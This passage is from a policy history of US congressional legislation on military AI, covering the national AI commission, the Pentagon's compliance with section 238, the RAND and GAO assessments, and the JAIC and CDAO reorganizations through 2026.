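Her subcommittee's mark was less ambitious. Its section 1051 would have required the Pentagon to review advances in AI through Griffin's office and the Defense Innovation Board, so the Pentagon would largely have been assessing itself. The review would have covered competitiveness, research, recruitment and data, but the mark didn't specifically require it to cover ethics or the risks of military AI.

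Stefanik and Langevin then sponsored an amendment that added an independent commission to the House bill. The Senate had no similar provision and accepted the House's without amendment, according to the U.S. House of Representatives statement. The provision became section 1051 of the final law, the same number the internal review had in the mark.

The commission had 15 members. The Defense Secretary appointed two, the Commerce Secretary appointed one, and Democratic and Republican leaders of six congressional committees appointed the other 12. Its mandate extended well beyond the Pentagon to the whole country's competitiveness, research and workforce. It also covered the ethics of military AI, the laws of war and the danger that AI could escalate a conflict. Schmidt chaired both the Defense Innovation Board and the new commission, which provided some continuity in leadership between the internal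 review and the independent body.

The law authorized up to $10 million for the commission from fiscal 2019 defense funds. The commission's first report to the president and Congress was due within 180 days of enactment, by February 9, 2019. The defense news site C4ISRNET reported that yearly public reports were to follow. Congress later extended the commission, which closed in October 2021.

### Fiscal 2020

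When Stefanik became ranking member in 2019, Langevin took over deciding what went into the subcommittee mark, though she could still propose and negotiate provisions. Two AI measures in the fiscal 2020 mark became law that December, and they are best credited to the bipartisan panel he led.

One provision ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for teaching AI to service members in relevant jobs. The curriculum had to include software coding, military uses of AI, ethical issues, bias and the technology's weaknesses. Stefanik had hardly raised the last three subjects in hearings.

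The other provision required a report twice a year on the JAIC's projects, its staff and its work with other parts of the department. Stefanik had twice pressed Deasy about integrating the Pentagon's AI projects, so she had a clear interest in this report. With regular written reports, the answer no longer depended on getting him to a hearing or on what he could remember there. That makes her support easy to understand, but it doesn't show that she drafted the provision.

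### Fiscal 2021

Stefanik played a larger part the following year. She and Langevin sponsored 11 provisions based on the AI Commission's recommendations, mostly about hiring and training technical staff. The committee's list of amendments from the July 2020 drafting session (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020) includes a "package of recommendations" from the commission under Stefanik's name. The package was in an en bloc amendment, a bundle of proposals that members vote on together. Bundling helps uncontroversial measures pass quickly, but it makes it hard to tell from the vote what members thought of each one.

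Stefanik and Langevin turned the commission's ideas into legislation. She had proposed the commission in 2018, and it was now supplying much of her AI agenda.

It is unclear how many of the 11 became law. Congress enacted the fiscal 2021 NDAA over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, and it contains at least four workforce measures of this kind:

- Training for human resources staff in how to recruit and manage technical workers.
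- A pilot program that lets applicants for technical jobs submit a portfolio of their work.
- A pilot program for self-directed training in advanced technologies.
- Part-time and fixed-term jobs in defense research for university faculty and students.

The changes were modest, and two were only pilots, but they addressed the shortage of skilled people that Deasy had described in 2018.

Section 232 made a bigger organizational change, amending section 238 so that the JAIC's director would report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense instead of the Chief Information Officer. According to a GreaterWrong summary of the law, section 232 also put more emphasis on acquiring mature AI technology and gave the Secretary more freedom over the center's staffing.

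The Deputy Secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, outranks both the Chief Information Officer and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so the center's director would now have a much better chance of settling disputes with the services. The change fit Stefanik's complaints about the JAIC's limited control over other AI projects, but it is unclear who wrote it. It differed from her 2018 mark, which gave the leading role to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

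## Whether the Pentagon did what the law required

Formally, the Pentagon did most of what section 238 required. It named a coordinating official, produced a strategy, adopted ethical principles and sent Congress a study. It did much worse on the questions Stefanik had asked Deasy, such as how many AI projects the department had and who was integrating them.

### The official, the strategy and the definition

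The Pentagon gave the coordinating job to Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director (not Patrick Shanahan, who signed the memo creating the center). *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research organization RAND, lists him as the designated official as of October 2019, so the Pentagon missed the August 2019 deadline by less than three months, if at all. Its choice meant that the person coordinating AI across the department worked for the Chief Information Officer.

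*Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, treats the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy as the plan section 238 required. The full strategy is secret, but the Pentagon released a public summary in February 2019. Officials from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) told GAO that the strategy came out before the center existed. If so, the strategy also predated the law, and the Pentagon met the requirement with a document it already had. That account is a little hard to reconcile with the public summary, which names the JAIC as the focal point for carrying out the strategy.

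The law asked for a roadmap, and the Pentagon's strategy was a weak response. GAO checked the strategy against ten things a good plan should contain. The strategy fully covered mission, goals, ethics and workforce, but only partly covered the other six, including resources, milestones and risk. For example, it listed some risks of AI but didn't explain how the Pentagon would reduce them. A JAIC official told GAO that the department hadn't worked out the resources when it issued the strategy.

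GAO also reviewed nine related plans, including those of the military services, and found that none fully described the money or the risks involved. An Army official said that performance measures normally go in a different kind of document. A Navy official said the service had too little AI in use to judge the risks. Part of the problem was that Section 238 didn't require the Pentagon to review the strategy periodically. The department replaced the strategy in November 2023 and set up a yearly review in March 2024.

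Section 238 also required the Secretary to define AI for the department's use. In March 2020 the Pentagon announced that a steering group had approved the definition in the department's 2018 strategy, which describes AI as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence. This was shorter and easier to remember than the five-part definition in Stefanik's mark, which the Pentagon didn't adopt, but it was no better at separating AI from ordinary software. GAO surveyed 39 defense organizations in 2021 and found that they still didn't define AI consistently.

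According to Tarraf and colleagues, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to develop ethical principles in July 2018, a month before Trump signed the NDAA, and the board approved them in October 2019. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate February 2022 report on weapons.

The JAIC and the Chief Information Officer set up the steering group, a working group and nine subcommittees to meet the requirement for regular meetings of senior officials. The JAIC missed a March 2020 deadline for a governance framework, according to C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020). Even with these groups, officials mostly coordinated informally. In GAO's survey, 94 percent of respondents used informal discussions with at least one partner organization,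 while formal interagency agreements covered only 23 percent of working relationships.

### RAND's study of the Pentagon

In December 2018 Jack Shanahan asked RAND for the study that section 238 required. The Pentagon later asked for more time, and the due date moved from August 13 to November 26, 2019. RAND described its work as "in the spirit of" the provision, but it also gave the legal deadline as its own and matched its recommendations to the topics in the law, so it is fair to say that the study fulfilled the requirement. Breaking Defense (2019) also described it as congressionally mandated.

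The provision asked for a "national-level review" that included the Pentagon's competitiveness in AI. But in January 2019 the congressional staff who had drafted it narrowed the study, telling RAND to examine whether the department was in a good position to build and buy AI rather than compare it with rivals. The staff already had plenty of reports on the technology and wanted some "myth busting". The study therefore did not answer what Stefanik had asked Porter in December 2018, which was how far ahead or behind the country was.

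RAND interviewed 68 people in government, including 59 at the Pentagon, and 34 people in companies and universities. It looked at organization, research and testing, adoption, innovation, data and talent. It also wrote six historical case studies and analyzed the Pentagon's AI investments in an annex that is not public. RAND did not interview anyone at the national laboratories or intelligence agencies, and it acknowledged that difficulty reaching companies could have biased its sample.

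The study found the Pentagon "significantly challenged" in every area. The main criticism of the JAIC was that it was supposed to coordinate the Pentagon's larger AI projects but lacked the authority to direct investments or stop a project that conflicted with the strategy. The center could keep a list of projects, but RAND doubted that this would do much to spread AI through the department.

The JAIC's budget problem was uncertainty about future funding. RAND said it had no basis for judging whether the center had enough money. But companies told its researchers that a change this large needed a sizable commitment over about five years, and the JAIC had no such commitment. RAND also could not determine whether the center could submit its own request in the Pentagon's long-term budget process.

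RAND also thought the JAIC lacked visibility, because people inside and outside the Pentagon were unsure what it was for. Some imagined a library of good practice, while others wanted an agency reporting to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. RAND thought the Pentagon needed a clearer idea of what it wanted from the JAIC, and that better publicity wouldn't fix the problem.

The JAIC sponsored the study, so the finding that the JAIC needed more power deserves some suspicion. I think the study is still credible on the center's limited authority, since Deasy had told Stefanik's subcommittee much the same thing. RAND also criticized the center for having no five-year plan. The study's most serious technical finding, which had little to do with the JAIC's rank, was that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring that it performed well and safely.

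### Counting the AI projects

More than two years after Griffin told Congress there were 592 AI projects, the Pentagon's inspector general was still telling the JAIC to develop a way to track them accurately.

The explanatory statement accompanying the 2021 appropriations law, rather than section 238, required a full count of the Pentagon's AI activities. The December 2020 statement raised concerns about poor coordination among the Pentagon's AI programs and gave the JAIC 120 days to list every AI activity, with its budget line, current and planned funding, and any industry or university partners.

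The JAIC sent Congress its first inventory in April 2021, with 685 entries. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) attributed 215 of them to the Navy, 80 to the Air Force, 33 to the Marine Corps and about 125 to other defense organizations, which leaves roughly 230 for the Army. Most of the projects were still in research and development.

The inventory had large gaps:

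- It left out all classified projects.
- It left out work funded from operations and maintenance accounts, including the JAIC's own operating budget.
- It gave no total for AI spending.
- It couldn't show which projects were related or were trying to solve the same problem.

The last gap mattered most for Stefanik's question about integration, because officials can't use a list to decide which projects to combine if it doesn't show overlap. The JAIC also couldn't estimate how many projects it had missed. Finding them all was difficult because AI is usually one part of a larger system, such as an aircraft, and budget documents don't list its cost separately.

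The JAIC counted budget accounts that contained AI work and sorted them into three categories recommended by the AI Commission. Griffin never explained what his figure included, so the difference between 592 and 685 is not evidence of growth.

In a March 2022 audit, GAO made seven recommendations, including that the Pentagon develop a roadmap for completing the inventory. The Pentagon agreed with all seven but had not fully carried out any by November 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Government watchdog prepares to assess Pentagon’s revamped AI strategy*. GAO eventually closed the roadmap recommendation because the Pentagon had produced a roadmap with dates, which it could do without finishing the inventory.

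GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that the Pentagon also could not fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that required AI skills. The department had described some AI roles but hadn't made anyone responsible for marking them in its personnel systems, so it could not reliably forecast how many people it would need. Deasy's estimate of several thousand, made five years earlier, was therefore hard to check.

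GAO's three recommendations on the workforce were all still open in September 2025, although the Pentagon had partly addressed one by improving its personnel plan. The Pentagon had promised to label the AI jobs by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by March 2027, but said it needed more money to do the work.

### The JAIC's growth and its changes of command

The JAIC grew quickly. Its budget rose from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021. It had about 30 people in December 2018 and 75 authorized posts for fiscal 2020. By June 2021 it had six large projects, including one that used maintenance records to predict which aircraft would need unusually long overhauls. It had also begun to shift effort from building its own tools to helping other offices build theirs.

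The center's main tool for coordinating AI work was the Joint Common Foundation, a shared cloud environment where offices could develop AI. By January 2023 the Pentagon had merged key parts of it into Advana, a data analysis platform. In September 2025 the CDAO told GAO that the department had ended support for the foundation. The CDAO said other systems now met the same needs.

Control of the Pentagon's central AI office changed several times:

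| From | Office | Reported to | Reason for the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | JAIC | Chief Information Officer | Deliver AI faster and coordinate existing work |
| 2021 | JAIC | Deputy Secretary | The fiscal 2021 NDAA required it |
| February 2022 | CDAO | Deputy Secretary | Bring data, AI and digital services together |
| August 2025 | CDAO | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Connect AI research more closely with its use |

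The 2021 law guaranteed the JAIC's director a direct line to the Deputy Secretary for two years. It also let the center award up to $75 million in new contracts through fiscal 2025. These changes partly addressed the weakness RAND had found, but neither provision, as GAO describes them, let the director stop or redirect the services' projects.

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO in December 2021, saying she wanted an "empowered" AI chief. The CDAO absorbed the JAIC in 2022, took charge of the Defense Digital Service, and worked alongside the Chief Data Officer. The JAIC had already moved from the Chief Information Officer to the Deputy Secretary under the 2021 law, although the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) presents the CDAO's creation as that move.

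On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO under Research and Engineering, a move CDAO (2025) confirmed six days later. Feinberg wanted one office to handle AI strategy, development and use, and cited the White House's AI Action Plan. This was close to what Stefanik's subcommittee had proposed in 2018, although his stated reasons were about current policy. The two-year guarantee in the 2021 law had expired by then.

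The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan said it signaled to the military that AI "isn't a priority". Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that the office could now work much faster. Both men are attached to the offices they helped run, so an outside audit is more useful. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* reported GAO's finding that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary, had little assurance that the services' research matched his priorities. Griffin had complained of a similar weakness in 2018. Being under Research and Engineering may bring the CDAO closer to researchers without giving it much more influence over the services.

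### How much Congress had to do with it

The Pentagon would probably have had a central AI office and ethical principles without section 238, since it had started on both before the law. The same may be true of the strategy.

Congress had more influence on what happened next. Section 238 prompted the RAND study, and the fiscal 2021 NDAA raised the JAIC's rank about a year after RAND criticized its lack of authority. Breaking Defense had predicted in 2019 that Congress would at least consider strengthening the center in that bill. The timing and substance suggest that the study helped, though many others, including the AI Commission, were making the same argument.

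The House Armed Services Committee also asked for GAO's 2022 audit, in its report on the fiscal 2021 bill. Stefanik was then a ranking member on the committee, but the request doesn't show who proposed it. The audit led to better plans and a common vocabulary for AI, though Congress deserves only part of the credit. The inventory roadmap that satisfied GAO came in response to a request from the White House budget office, following President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

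### The arrangement in 2026

Feinberg's August 2025 memo gave Michael 60 days to produce a new AI strategy, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Pentagon, by then also calling itself the Department of War, issued one on January 9, 2026, nearly five months after the memo. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three memoranda issued that day on AI, data and innovation.

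The strategy centers on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Department of War (2026) promised each a single accountable leader, a tight schedule and measurable results. One project is to write a playbook for developing and using AI agents in office work. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), project leaders must demonstrate progress to Feinberg and Michael every month, and the first demonstrations are due in July 2026. The CDAO, now under Cameron Stanley, supports all seven projects.

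This is more specific than the 2018 strategy, and it addresses some of RAND's and GAO's complaints about missing measures. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emphasized measuring speed. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that Stanley's team had 30 days to define "AI deployment velocity metrics". Those can measure how fast the military receives a tool, but not whether it works reliably or whether anyone has tested it properly.

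Congress has since given the Deputy Secretary another AI job. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the fiscal 2026 NDAA created a steering committee, led by the Deputy Secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to prepare the Pentagon for more advanced AI. GAO has also kept auditing, and in a report on how agencies buy AI, it recommended that the Pentagon systematically collect lessons from its purchases and share them with other agencies. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation.

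Six of GAO's seven recommendations from 2022 are closed. The remaining one is for the Pentagon to define what each organization is responsible for when they work together on AI. The CDAO issued a charter in November 2024 but not the directive meant to define those roles. The 2025 move then required changes to the charter. In August 2026, officials told GAO they expected to finish both documents by April 2027, more than eight years after section 238 became law.
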